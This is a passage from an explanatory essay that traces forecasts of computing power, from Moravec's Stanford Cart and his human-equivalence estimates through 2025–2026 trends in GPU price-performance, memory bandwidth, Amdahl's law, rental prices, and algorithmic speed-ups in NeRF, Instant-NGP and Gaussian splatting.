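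He supplied one three years later, for a much narrower task than human vision. The crossing partly supports both men's views. It showed that a 1970s computer could find its way around a room by sight if it had five hours, and Moravec achieved this by inventing a better way to take pictures. McCarthy had already seen the value of small demonstrations. When Moravec begged for a $4,000 video transmitter, McCarthy agreed to pay for it once the Cart project had shown some ability to do vision. Within a month, Moravec wrote a program that found the same features in two pictures and roughly calculated their distances.

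In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still maintained that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that if a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand the task. That may be true, but it is of little use in forecasting, as Stein-Perlman complained of similar claims about hardware.

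Moravec later answered in *Ripples and Puddles* that the view can seem plausible for reasoning but is absurd for the senses, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second. If data arrive at one megabyte per second, a computer that executes a million instructions per second has about one instruction for each byte, which is barely enough to read the data, let alone interpret them.

Recent experience in computer vision supports Moravec on the amount of computation. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialised vision systems, only for a simple system trained with far more computation to beat his approach in early 2021. He takes this as support for Moravec's essay. His experience doesn't support the claim that McCarthy attacked, though, because the 2021 system was not a solution already known in 1976 that needed only a faster computer.

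### The slow-demonstration test

McCarthy's challenge works as a general test of whether a program, given real input and as much time as it needs, produces a result good enough for the intended use. If it does, the capability needs only faster or cheaper computation to become practical, and the gap formula can be used to estimate when that will happen. If the result is still poor, the capability lacks a method, and hardware trends alone are not enough to predict when someone will find one.

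By this test, the Cart needed only faster hardware in 1979 to make steering around chairs in a quiet room practical. Faster hardware alone would not have let it steer around white cardboard, although the repair turned out to be small.

A successful run supports a forecast only for the standard of performance it reached. Suppose the 1979 program had run about 550 times faster, moving the Cart at 0.6 metres per second, a slow walk. At one blunder every 30 metres, it would have blundered every 50 seconds. Moravec later found that companies rejected robots that got lost or stuck in a corner after a month of perfect work, but became forgiving after about six months. Much of what separated the Cart from a product was therefore reliability, which running time doesn't measure.

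A failure is harder to interpret. The computer may be so slow that even one run is impractical. If a task should take a second and the computer is too slow by a factor of a trillion, the demonstration would take over 30,000 years. The computer may also have too little memory, or the scene may change before the computation finishes, as it did when the shadows moved. Moravec avoided the shadow problem by replaying recorded pictures, but a recording can test only part of a robot. Once the program makes a different decision, the robot would be somewhere else and would need pictures that nobody took.

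### Moravec's forecasts

In the 1976 essay, Moravec also predicted when the missing computing power would arrive. At the time, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than the KA model. He expected the same money to buy the equivalent of a million of them in ten years, which would make human equivalence possible by about 1986.

Moravec needed a thousandfold improvement in a decade. By his own account, prices had been falling tenfold every five years, which would give only a hundredfold improvement in that time, but he assumed that mass-produced processors would speed up the decline. The doubling times he published later (two years in the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s) imply about a 64-fold improvement between 1976 and 1986, so a million-dollar computer would have fallen short by a factor of about 16.

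In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his first estimate, written up in 1974, was for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. His 1976 essay gave a much bolder estimate of the cost.

| Forecast made | Operations per second for a human-level machine | Kind of computer | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1 trillion | $1 million | about 1986 |
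| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 | about 2030 |

The required power rose a hundredfold because Moravec redid the calculation. He compared the retina with vision programs that did the same work, then scaled up to the whole brain, first by neuron count and later by volume. A hundredfold error in the required power amounts to 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years if computing power doubles every two years. He also specified a much cheaper computer each time.

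Around 2004, computing fell to the price he had forecast for 1986, but nobody had software that could give a robot human-level abilities. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed over 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $6 million. That is more than 1.6 trillion operations per second for each million dollars.

Hardware has since passed Moravec's highest estimate. The example chip in the opening section, with round numbers loosely modelled on Nvidia's H100, performs 800 trillion operations per second, eight times his estimate for the brain, and rents for $2 an hour. His forecast of a $1,000 computer is harder to judge from that price, because $1,000 would rent the chip for only three weeks. The speeds also aren't directly comparable, because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, while the chip reaches its speed only on simple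 arithmetic that it can do in parallel.

Moravec's robot forecasts were less accurate than his hardware forecasts. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected that a thousandfold increase in computing power during the 1990s would make robots as competent as reptiles. The increase came, but by 2000 he was comparing the best robots to guppies. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) gives 2010 as a possible date for "universal robots", machines that could do almost any simple chore with a computer running 5,000 million instructions per second. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he moved the date to 2020 and doubled the computing power. No such robot had appeared by the end of 2020, and the $2-an-hour chip is about 80,000 times faster than the computer he specified.

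His predictions about indoor navigation were more accurate. Robots were mapping office corridors in real time by the early 1990s, and by 2003 he expected useful mobile robots within a decade and cheap vacuum cleaners that learned their way around a home. Such vacuum cleaners are now common.

The difference fits the slow-demonstration test. The Cart had already crossed a room by sight, so navigation mostly needed more speed and fewer mistakes. For the universal robot, Moravec had no machine that did household chores, even slowly. He relied on a comparison between computers and lizard brains, which indicates how much computing power might be enough but not how to write the program.

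### Thirty years at one million instructions per second

Moravec had also assumed that AI researchers would get the faster computers. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he estimates that the machines used for AI and robotics stayed at about 1 MIPS, a million instructions per second, from 1960 to 1990. The figure is rough, since Earnest puts the KL-10 at about 2.5 MIPS. Computing became far cheaper during those decades, but researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

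In the mid-1960s, defence money gave AI laboratories access to computers that cost $10 million. They had to use $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each researcher eventually had a computer, but it was no more powerful than the mainframe it replaced. From about 1990 prices could hardly fall further, so better hardware made computers faster instead of cheaper. Robots' computers went from 1 MIPS to 1,000 MIPS in ten years.

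These figures are not quite consistent. By Moravec's doubling times, a dollar bought about 18,000 times as much computing in 1990 as in the mid-1960s, while the price of a research computer fell by a factor of one thousand to a few thousand. The computers should therefore have become perhaps 5 to 18 times faster. Still, most of the improvement clearly went into lower prices.

Chess avoided the stall because computer companies, wanting the prestige of beating the world champion, lent researchers their best machines and designed special chips. Moravec estimated that IBM's Deep Blue, which won in 1997, calculated chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS.

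Moravec thinks robotics might have advanced sooner if it had also used supercomputers, but that using them would have been pointless because of the cost. A computer that drives a vehicle replaces a driver, whose work he valued at about $10 an hour, and supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. Even a robot that worked perfectly would have cost at least 50 times as much as the driver. Many researchers also believed, as McCarthy did, that 1 MIPS was enough for any human skill if someone wrote the right program, so they had little reason to ask for more computing power.

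A forecaster in 1979 would have estimated that computer speed had to double about nine times for the Cart to reach a slow walking pace. At one doubling every two years, that would have happened in 1997. In 2000, Moravec's laboratory had a program that could guide a robot indoors at that pace on a 1,000 MIPS computer, and high-end personal computers were just becoming that fast. The forecast was close even though the computers available to roboticists got no faster for the first eleven years and then doubled in speed every year. The program had also changed. From about 20 sets of pictures, the Cart had mapped a few dozen points, while the program of 2000 filled in about 100,000 small cells of a three-dimensional map, using methods that had cut the computation needed for such maps a hundredfold.

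## How fast hardware improves, and which measure matters

Assuming a doubling every two years gave nearly the right date for the Cart, but the figure was chosen for convenience. Hardware has no single doubling time. Arithmetic gets cheaper faster than memory does, and the largest clusters grow partly because companies buy more chips. Someone who uses the growth rate of clusters to predict when a task that depends on memory will become practical can be wrong by decades.

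### Measured doubling times

Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter, from early 2023 to the end of 2025, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3). The calculation multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher just by doing less precise arithmetic.

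Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one big jump are weak evidence for a long forecast, but a longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

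The largest clusters have grown much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fitted trends to 57 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful at the time. Their performance grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. Power grew 2.0 times a year and hardware cost 1.9 times, so performance per dollar rose by only about a third each year. The nine-month doubling therefore describes how large a job the richest laboratory can run, but is a poor guide to what a job of fixed size will cost.

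*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in single chips, using the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second, doubled every 3.41 years. Because the best memory is expensive, bandwidth per dollar of launch price grew by only 7.8% a year, which means it doubled about every nine years. Adjusting prices for inflation, which the paper does not do, would shorten that time somewhat. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives longer doubling times, 2.3 years for computation and 4.1 for bandwidth, but it also shows memory lagging behind computation, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

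| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Wait for a 480-fold gain | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the largest clusters | 150% | 9 months | 7 years | Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 |
| Peak 16-bit speed of one chip | 62% | 1.4 years | 13 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 |
| Price-performance of chips bought | 49% | 1.7 years | 15 years | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 |
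| Performance per watt of the largest clusters | 34% | 2.4 years | 21 years | Pilz and colleagues, 2019–2025 |
| Memory bandwidth of one chip | 23% | 3.4 years | 30 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years | 82 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 |

A 480-fold gain would cut our eight-hour task to one minute, or cut its cost by the same factor. Reaching that gain would take from 7 to 82 years, depending on the row of the table.

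Price-performance is the right measure for a company deciding whether a service would pay for itself. For a robot that carries its own battery, performance per watt matters more, because a cheaper chip doesn't help if it drains the battery in ten minutes. Memory bandwidth largely determines how quickly a language model responds to a single user. The size of the largest clusters matters for the biggest training runs.

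All these figures use the manufacturers' peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. They also include improvements that can happen only once. Between 2016 and 2017, Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, then circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, the main operation in AI. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per watt doubled every 1.57 years for the best chip of each year since 2007. For the clusters, whose data begin in 2019, the doubling time is 2.4 years. Nvidia's one-time gains probably explain part of the difference, and the slower figure seems the safer guide to the future.

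Huang's law, the trend Nvidia favours and named after its chief executive, is faster still. It compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this change in precision nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. An AI model that works well with 4-bit numbers gets the extra speed, but the number of bits can be halved at most twice more.

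The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip has fallen since 2022, because the company has given space on the chip to AI arithmetic instead. A scientist whose program needs 64-bit precision could therefore find the newest chip slower, even after AI chips have doubled in speed several times.

The table also leaves out how fast one processor works through steps that have to happen in order. In the late 1990s, Intel's desktop processors improved by roughly 70% a year, and every program ran faster without anyone rewriting it. That pace ended in the mid-2000s. Desktop processors reached 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest ran at about 6 billion, less than double. Each cycle now does more work, so clock speed understates the gain. But modern chips owe much of their speed to having more circuits working side by side, so a program that can use only one processor has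 not benefited from most of the progress in the table.

### Dividing a task among many chips

Parallel computing means splitting a task among processors that work at the same time. If our eight-hour task divides perfectly, a thousand chips finish it in 29 seconds. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $16 whether it runs on one chip or a thousand. Renting more chips may therefore be enough to make a slow demonstration fast. Rendering film frames and searching a million documents both divide well, because each frame or document can be processed without the results from the others.

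Most tasks have some steps that must wait for earlier results. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely those steps limit the gain. Take the running time on one processor as 1, and let s be the share of it that goes to sequential steps. With n processors, the sequential steps take as long as before and the remaining work takes one nth of its former time:

time = s + (1 − s) / n

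speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 5% of the work is sequential, the speed-up can never exceed 20. Ten processors give a speed-up of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6, so the last 900 processors add only 2.8.

In the eight-hour task, the 5% that must run sequentially takes 24 minutes. A thousand chips finish the rest in 27 seconds, so the whole run takes about 24 and a half minutes. Renting all thousand for the whole run raises the cost from $16 to about $815, because 999 of them sit idle for 24 minutes. Running the sequential steps on one chip and renting the others only for the 27 seconds would bring the cost back to about $16, but the run would take just as long.

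The same limit applies inside a chip. If a new chip is faster because it has more circuits working in parallel, the sequential 24 minutes don't get shorter. Only a faster single processor or an algorithm with fewer sequential steps can shorten them. Moravec's mapping and planning set the same kind of limit for the Cart. Amdahl's formula also overstates the speedup, because it leaves out the time processors spend sending each other results.

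Amdahl's law is less limiting when the goal is to do more work in the same time. Suppose a studio makes a scene more elaborate, so that the parallel part of the job becomes a thousand times larger while the sequential part stays at 24 minutes. A thousand chips would still finish in eight hours. Large clusters are therefore often much better for jobs that were previously too large to attempt than for speeding up existing ones.

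### Why language models write one token at a time

A chip can do much of the arithmetic for each token in parallel, but a language model must generate tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore takes 2,000 passes through the model. In the opening section's example, the chip needed 8 milliseconds per pass to read 8 billion parameters from memory, so the answer would take 16 seconds. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed but the same memory would take just as long.

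Faster memory shortens the time chips spend reading data from memory, but not the time they spend exchanging results when they share a large model. According to Epoch AI's rule for models that use all their parameters for every token, the speed at which a provider can serve a model rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore raises speed by only 26%. Doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth, which would take about ten years, since bandwidth doubles every 3.4 years. Shrinking the model has a larger effect, because speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size writes twice as fast.

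Providers get around part of the sequential limit with techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them in a single pass. This works because the large model can check several tokens in parallel, even though it can only generate them one at a time. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding can double a large model's speed at no extra cost and with no loss of quality.

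Specialized chips can directly reduce the time spent reading memory. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a Czech news report, Amazon has paired its Trainium3 chip with another that keeps its data in SRAM, a much faster memory built into the chip itself. Trainium3 processes the user's request, which can be split up and handled in parallel because all the words are already there, and the new chip generates the answer. Amazon claims that a programming model called Ergo writes up to 2,200 tokens per second on the pair, against just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. By the cube-root rule, ordinary improvements in bandwidth would take more than twenty years to match that roughly fivefold speed-up. Only Amazon has reported these speeds, and from 1 December 2026 it offers the system as a limited preview. Still, the claim is a good reason not to treat the memory trend as a limit,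 since a designer willing to pay for a different kind of memory can get well ahead of it.

Batching, which serves many users with one reading of the parameters, works less well than it did when most conversations were short. A model stores data about the whole conversation so far in a key-value cache, and each user has a separate cache. These caches grow very large for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools and reading the results. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI systems, describes agent sessions that grow past 100,000 tokens, while many of the replies are only a few hundred tokens long.

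The calculation from the opening section gives very different results for such users. Suppose that each has 262,000 tokens of context and that the model's notes take up 100,000 bytes per token, which is plausible for a model of that size. One user's notes then fill 26 gigabytes, more than the model itself, which takes up 16. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for two such users instead of 400. To produce one token for each of them, it has to read the parameters once and both users' notes, which takes 34 milliseconds. The chip therefore produces about 58 tokens per second in total, compared with 50,000 for 400 short conversations, although its peak arithmetic speed is the same in both cases.

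In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once if each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000, according to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Their capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times.

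Most of this increase, which seems to contradict the memory wall, came from one change of chip generation. On the index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, the Nvidia chip it succeeds. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to increase capacity by a factor of only about 2.2. The index is also a model of what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it against a real language model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. The 4.6 figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating a doubling time, though it does give good reason to distrust peak arithmetic speed as a measure of inference.

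### Whether the doublings will continue

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading cluster would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the industry could probably obtain the chips and the money, and that electricity would be the main obstacle. This is plausible because if performance grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and performance per watt by only 1.34, power has to grow by a factor of nearly 1.9 a year.

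Growth had not slowed by late 2026. In March 2025 the largest known system was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, with 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its successor, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. That is about 7.5 times as much in 20 months, whereas the trend would have given 4.6 times. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the newer estimate covers a whole data centre. But the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has also kept growing by 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times during the rush of 2023.

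Construction times may later slow the growth in computing power. A laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion of investment, the existing chip factories would no longer be enough, and a new one takes four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year between the plan and the finished product. These delays add up because investors want to see what the last expansion earned before they pay for the next. A laboratory would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030 if the trend simply continued, or around 2035 with the delays.

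The argument is weakest in assuming that those delays are fixed. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes about two years. Epoch AI concedes that the effect could be smaller than it estimates, but still expects a slowdown. That seems right for the largest clusters, because they also depend on advanced chip factories, which nobody has yet built that quickly.

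Individual chips could keep improving even if clusters grew more slowly, but part of their extra speed has come from larger designs that use more electricity and cost more. Nvidia's best chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and the launch price of the best chip rose by almost 23% a year. Single pieces of silicon are also close to the largest size that factory equipment can print, so since 2024 Nvidia has joined two pieces to make one chip. Further doublings are still possible, but each will probably need more power and more silicon than the last.

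Memory is the most immediate problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. Memory is also the component whose performance per dollar improves most slowly, so cheaper arithmetic saves less and less. This is Amdahl's law applied to cost. If memory is two-thirds of the cost and its price stays the same, making everything else free would cut the total by only a third. A shortage of memory chips makes this worse because it can raise the price of memory.

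### What renters pay

Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years is based on purchase prices, but many people who run AI models rent their chips by the hour. Rents depend on supply and demand, and they rose in 2026.

According to the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, then began recovering in the spring. By October, rents were above their level at the start of the year by 54% for the H100, 111% for the B200 and 143% for the H200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases of 35%, 120% and 160%, respectively. The two reports are not independent, because both use Ornn Data figures published by Andreessen Horowitz, a technology investment firm that may favor evidence of strong demand. The size of the increase is uncertain, but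 other sources also report a rise. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* describes increases in China and attributes them mainly to demand for inference.

Even the current rent for one chip depends on which price is used. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius had just raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports. Nebius also raised prices by 19 to 21% for its other Nvidia chips and by about 41% for ordinary computer memory. A forecaster could reasonably start from $2.74 or $4.50, which differ by 0.7 doublings, or more than a year of improvement at Epoch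 AI's rate.

The imaginary chip in the opening section delivered 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar when rented at $2 an hour. At $2.74 an hour, the same chip delivers about 1.05 × 10^18. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, a rise of 35 to 54% in the rent of an H100 cancels roughly nine to thirteen months of progress. The B200's rent more than doubled, which cancels almost two years.

Newer chips can still cost less per unit of work. From October 2026, Nebius charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 and $5.40 for an H200, a ratio of 1.76. In Epoch AI's index, the closely related GB300 has eight times the H200's capacity for running agents. Even if a B300 had only four times the capacity, each unit of work would cost less than half as much as on an H200. A user who switched from the H200 to the B300 that autumn could therefore have paid less per task even though every rental price on the list was rising. Users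 who were already on the newest chips in January could not save money this way.

Part of the purchase price is also profit, which can change without any technical progress. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. But Google designs the TPU itself, and the comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. An outside customer would have paid more for the TPU.

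A forecast of when a task becomes affordable needs separate estimates of how much work a new chip will do and what an hour on it will cost. Over ten years, the chip's performance probably matters more, since high rents encourage companies to build, and new supply should eventually bring rents back towards the cost of the chips. Over one or two years, rents can easily matter more, much as Moravec's colleagues gained little speed from three decades of better hardware. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A gigawatt data centre begun in late 2026 would open around the end of 2028, and a chip factory begun at the same time would open around 2031.

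## How much of the speed-up comes from better algorithms

Hardware performance on a fixed task usually takes well over a year to double, while a better algorithm can immediately cut the computation a hundredfold on existing chips. To measure the gain from an algorithm, researchers need to compare methods on the same task, to the same standard, and adjust for improvements in the chips. Scene reconstruction suits this comparison unusually well because researchers test new methods on shared sets of pictures, score the results in the same way and state which chip they used.

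### How a neural radiance field learns a scene

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) stored a whole scene in a small neural network called a neural radiance field. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network outputs the colour seen at that point from that direction, and a density, which describes how much the point blocks light. The density should be near zero in air and high at a table top.

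To compute one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along the ray, and adds up the colours:

pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ × (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) × cᵢ

Tᵢ = exp(−(σ₁δ₁ + … + σᵢ₋₁δᵢ₋₁))

Here cᵢ and σᵢ are the colour and density at the i-th point, and δᵢ is the distance to the next one. The bracket is the share of light that the point blocks. Tᵢ is the share of the ray that reaches the point, so anything behind a solid wall adds nothing to the pixel.

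The network starts with random parameters, so its first pixels are wrong. The program compares them with the same pixels in the photographs and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the squared error. The program isn't given the positions of the objects, but a wall in the wrong place may fit one photograph and won't match others taken from elsewhere, so after enough corrections the density settles roughly where the real surfaces are. The program does need the camera's position for each photograph. For real scenes, Mildenhall and colleagues first calculated these positions with COLMAP, the conventional program from the opening section.

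Image quality in this field usually means the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels on pictures that the program did not learn from. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

NeRF gives its network the coordinates of each point, along with the sines and cosines of each coordinate at a series of doubling frequencies, which help it reproduce fine detail. It averaged 31.0 decibels on eight computer-generated objects, with 100 training pictures of each, but only 28.8 when the network received the coordinates alone. Ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error, and three more mean about half.

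NeRF took one to two days to learn one scene on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Each training step used 4,096 rays and queried a network 256 times per ray, which made about a million queries per step. A scene needed 100,000 to 300,000 steps, or 100 to 300 billion queries. Many of these were for points in empty air or behind objects, although NeRF reduced the waste by sampling each ray coarsely first and then adding points where the first pass had found something.

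Faster chips alone could have cut the run from days to minutes, but hardly to seconds. The two stored networks together take up 5 megabytes, which implies about 600,000 parameters each. At 2 FLOP per parameter, and about three times that when the program also works out the corrections, the whole run takes roughly 4 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP. The imaginary chip in the opening section would need 8 to 24 minutes at full speed, and probably longer in practice, because small networks seldom keep a large chip fully busy.

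Drawing a finished scene was also slow, at about 30 seconds per picture on the same V100. Video at 30 frames per second would have needed a 900-fold speed-up, or 9.8 doublings.

NeRF was a slow demonstration in the sense used here, because it produced high-quality images but did so slowly. An earlier method, LLFF, could process a small set of pictures in under ten minutes, but it scored only 24.9 decibels on the eight objects and could take up more than 15 gigabytes of storage for a single scene.

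### From two days to fifteen seconds

Less than two years later, *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2022) reduced the learning time to seconds. Its program, Instant-NGP, stores most of what it learns about a scene in tables and needs only a very small network to interpret them.

The program lays 16 grids over the scene, from coarse to fine, and stores two learned numbers for each grid corner. For any point, it looks up the eight surrounding corners in every grid, blends their numbers according to how near each corner is, and passes the resulting 32 numbers to the network. The network's hidden layers are 64 units wide, compared with 256 for most of NeRF's. A correction now changes only the tiny network and the table entries near the sampled points, so each step takes little computation.

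The finest grids have far more corners than the tables have room for. A hash function, which is a short calculation, assigns each corner to a table entry almost at random, so some corners share an entry. This sharing doesn't ruin the picture, for two reasons. A corner on a visible surface affects the pixels much more than one in empty air, so its corrections dominate the shared entry. Two points also rarely share entries in all 16 grids at once.

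Instant-NGP also keeps a rough map of which parts of the scene are empty and skips them. It averages 3 to 26 samples per ray, depending on the object, compared with NeRF's 256 queries.

After 15 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for gamers and artists, Instant-NGP scored 31.4 decibels on the same eight objects, slightly better than NeRF. Mildenhall and colleagues give a time of one to two days for NeRF, so Instant-NGP was 5,760 to 11,520 times faster. Theschedule of 12 hours, which they give as the minimum for all the single-scene methods they compared, would make the speed-up 2,880.

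The faster chip accounts for little of this speed-up. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 3090 has a peak speed of about 36 trillion 32-bit operations per second and the V100 about 15 trillion, a ratio of 2.4. Their memory bandwidth is almost equal. Dividing the total speed-up by 2.4 leaves a factor of 1,200 if NeRF took 12 hours, and 2,400 to 4,800 if it took one to two days. In the one-to-two-day case, the total speed-up is 12.5 to 13.5 doublings, and the faster chip contributed 1.3 of them, or about a tenth.

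Müller and colleagues ran a control that helps divide up the rest of the speed-up. They ran a NeRF-style network, with sine waves instead of tables, in their own program on the same RTX 3090. It came within a decibel of NeRF's quality after about five minutes. The version with tables passed that level after 5 to 15 seconds, so they credit the tables and the smaller network with a 20- to 60-fold gain.

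| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| Faster chip | about 2.4 |
| Faster program and fewer samples per ray, with a NeRF-style network | 120 to 240 |
| Tables and a smaller network, at 15 seconds | 20 |
| Total | 5,760 to 11,520 |

The middle factor is the least certain, because the control stopped slightly short of NeRF's quality, which inflates the figure, and Müller and colleagues did not measure how much came from skipping empty space. They report that their hand-written code for the graphics chip ran around ten times faster than a plain version in Python. The chip spends less time idle between operations, but the number of operations may be the same, so this gain is neither better hardware nor, strictly, algorithmic progress.

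The speed-up also depends on the scene. One test scene shows shiny balls made of different materials. Their appearance changes with the viewpoint, which puts Instant-NGP's small network at a disadvantage. Instant-NGP had not quite matched NeRF on this scene after one minute, but it had after five. The speed-up there was therefore less than 2,880-fold, even if NeRF took the full two days.

This case tests the gap formula. A forecaster in March 2020 who assumed a hardware doubling time of 1.7 years and algorithms that halve the work every nine months would have expected 1.9 doublings a year. At that rate, a 15-second NeRF would have taken six and a half to seven years, but it took 22 months. A new method's first version is often very inefficient because its inventors are trying to show that it works at all, and the first people to optimise it can find speed-ups that later ones cannot.

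### Replacing the network with blobs

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) dropped the network and described a scene as one to five million blobs. Each blob is a three-dimensional Gaussian, densest at its centre and fading outwards, with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. The colour can vary with the viewing direction, which allows for reflections.

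The blobs begin as the sparse set of points that a program like COLMAP produces while it works out the camera positions. Training then moves, stretches and recolours them to fit the photographs. It also copies small blobs that leave gaps, splits large blobs that cover too much detail, and deletes blobs that have become almost transparent.

To draw a picture, the program projects each blob onto the screen, which is called splatting, then sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back. The blending formula is essentially the same as NeRF's. The program needs less computation because its list of blobs contains only the places where something is, whereas NeRF has to query points along each ray to find out whether anything is there.

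Kerbl and colleagues tested on photographs of real places, which are harder than single computer-generated objects, so decibel scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable. They compared their method with Mip-NeRF 360, a descendant of NeRF that had the best image quality at the time. The lower rows of the table are averages over Mip-NeRF 360's own test scenes.

| Method | Test | Chip | Training time per scene | PSNR (decibels) |
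|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF | Synthetic objects | V100 | 1 to 2 days | 31.0 |
| NeRF-style network in Instant-NGP | Synthetic objects | RTX 3090 | 5 minutes | 30.1 |
| Instant-NGP | Synthetic objects | RTX 3090 | 15 seconds | 31.4 |
| Instant-NGP | Synthetic objects | RTX 3090 | 5 minutes | 33.2 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | Real scenes | A100 | 48 hours | 27.7 |
| Instant-NGP, larger version | Real scenes | A6000 | 7 min 30 s | 25.6 |
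| Gaussian splatting, short run | Real scenes | A6000 | 6 min 25 s | 25.6 |
| Gaussian splatting, full run | Real scenes | A6000 | 41 min 33 s | 27.2 |

The full run of Gaussian splatting was 69 times faster than Mip-NeRF 360, counting Mip-NeRF 360's 12 hours on four chips as 48 hours. Mip-NeRF 360 ran on A100s, which Kerbl and colleagues note are faster than the A6000 used for Gaussian splatting, so adjusting for the difference in chips would make the gain from the algorithm larger. Quality was about equal. Gaussian splatting scored half a decibel lower but did better on two other measures of image similarity.

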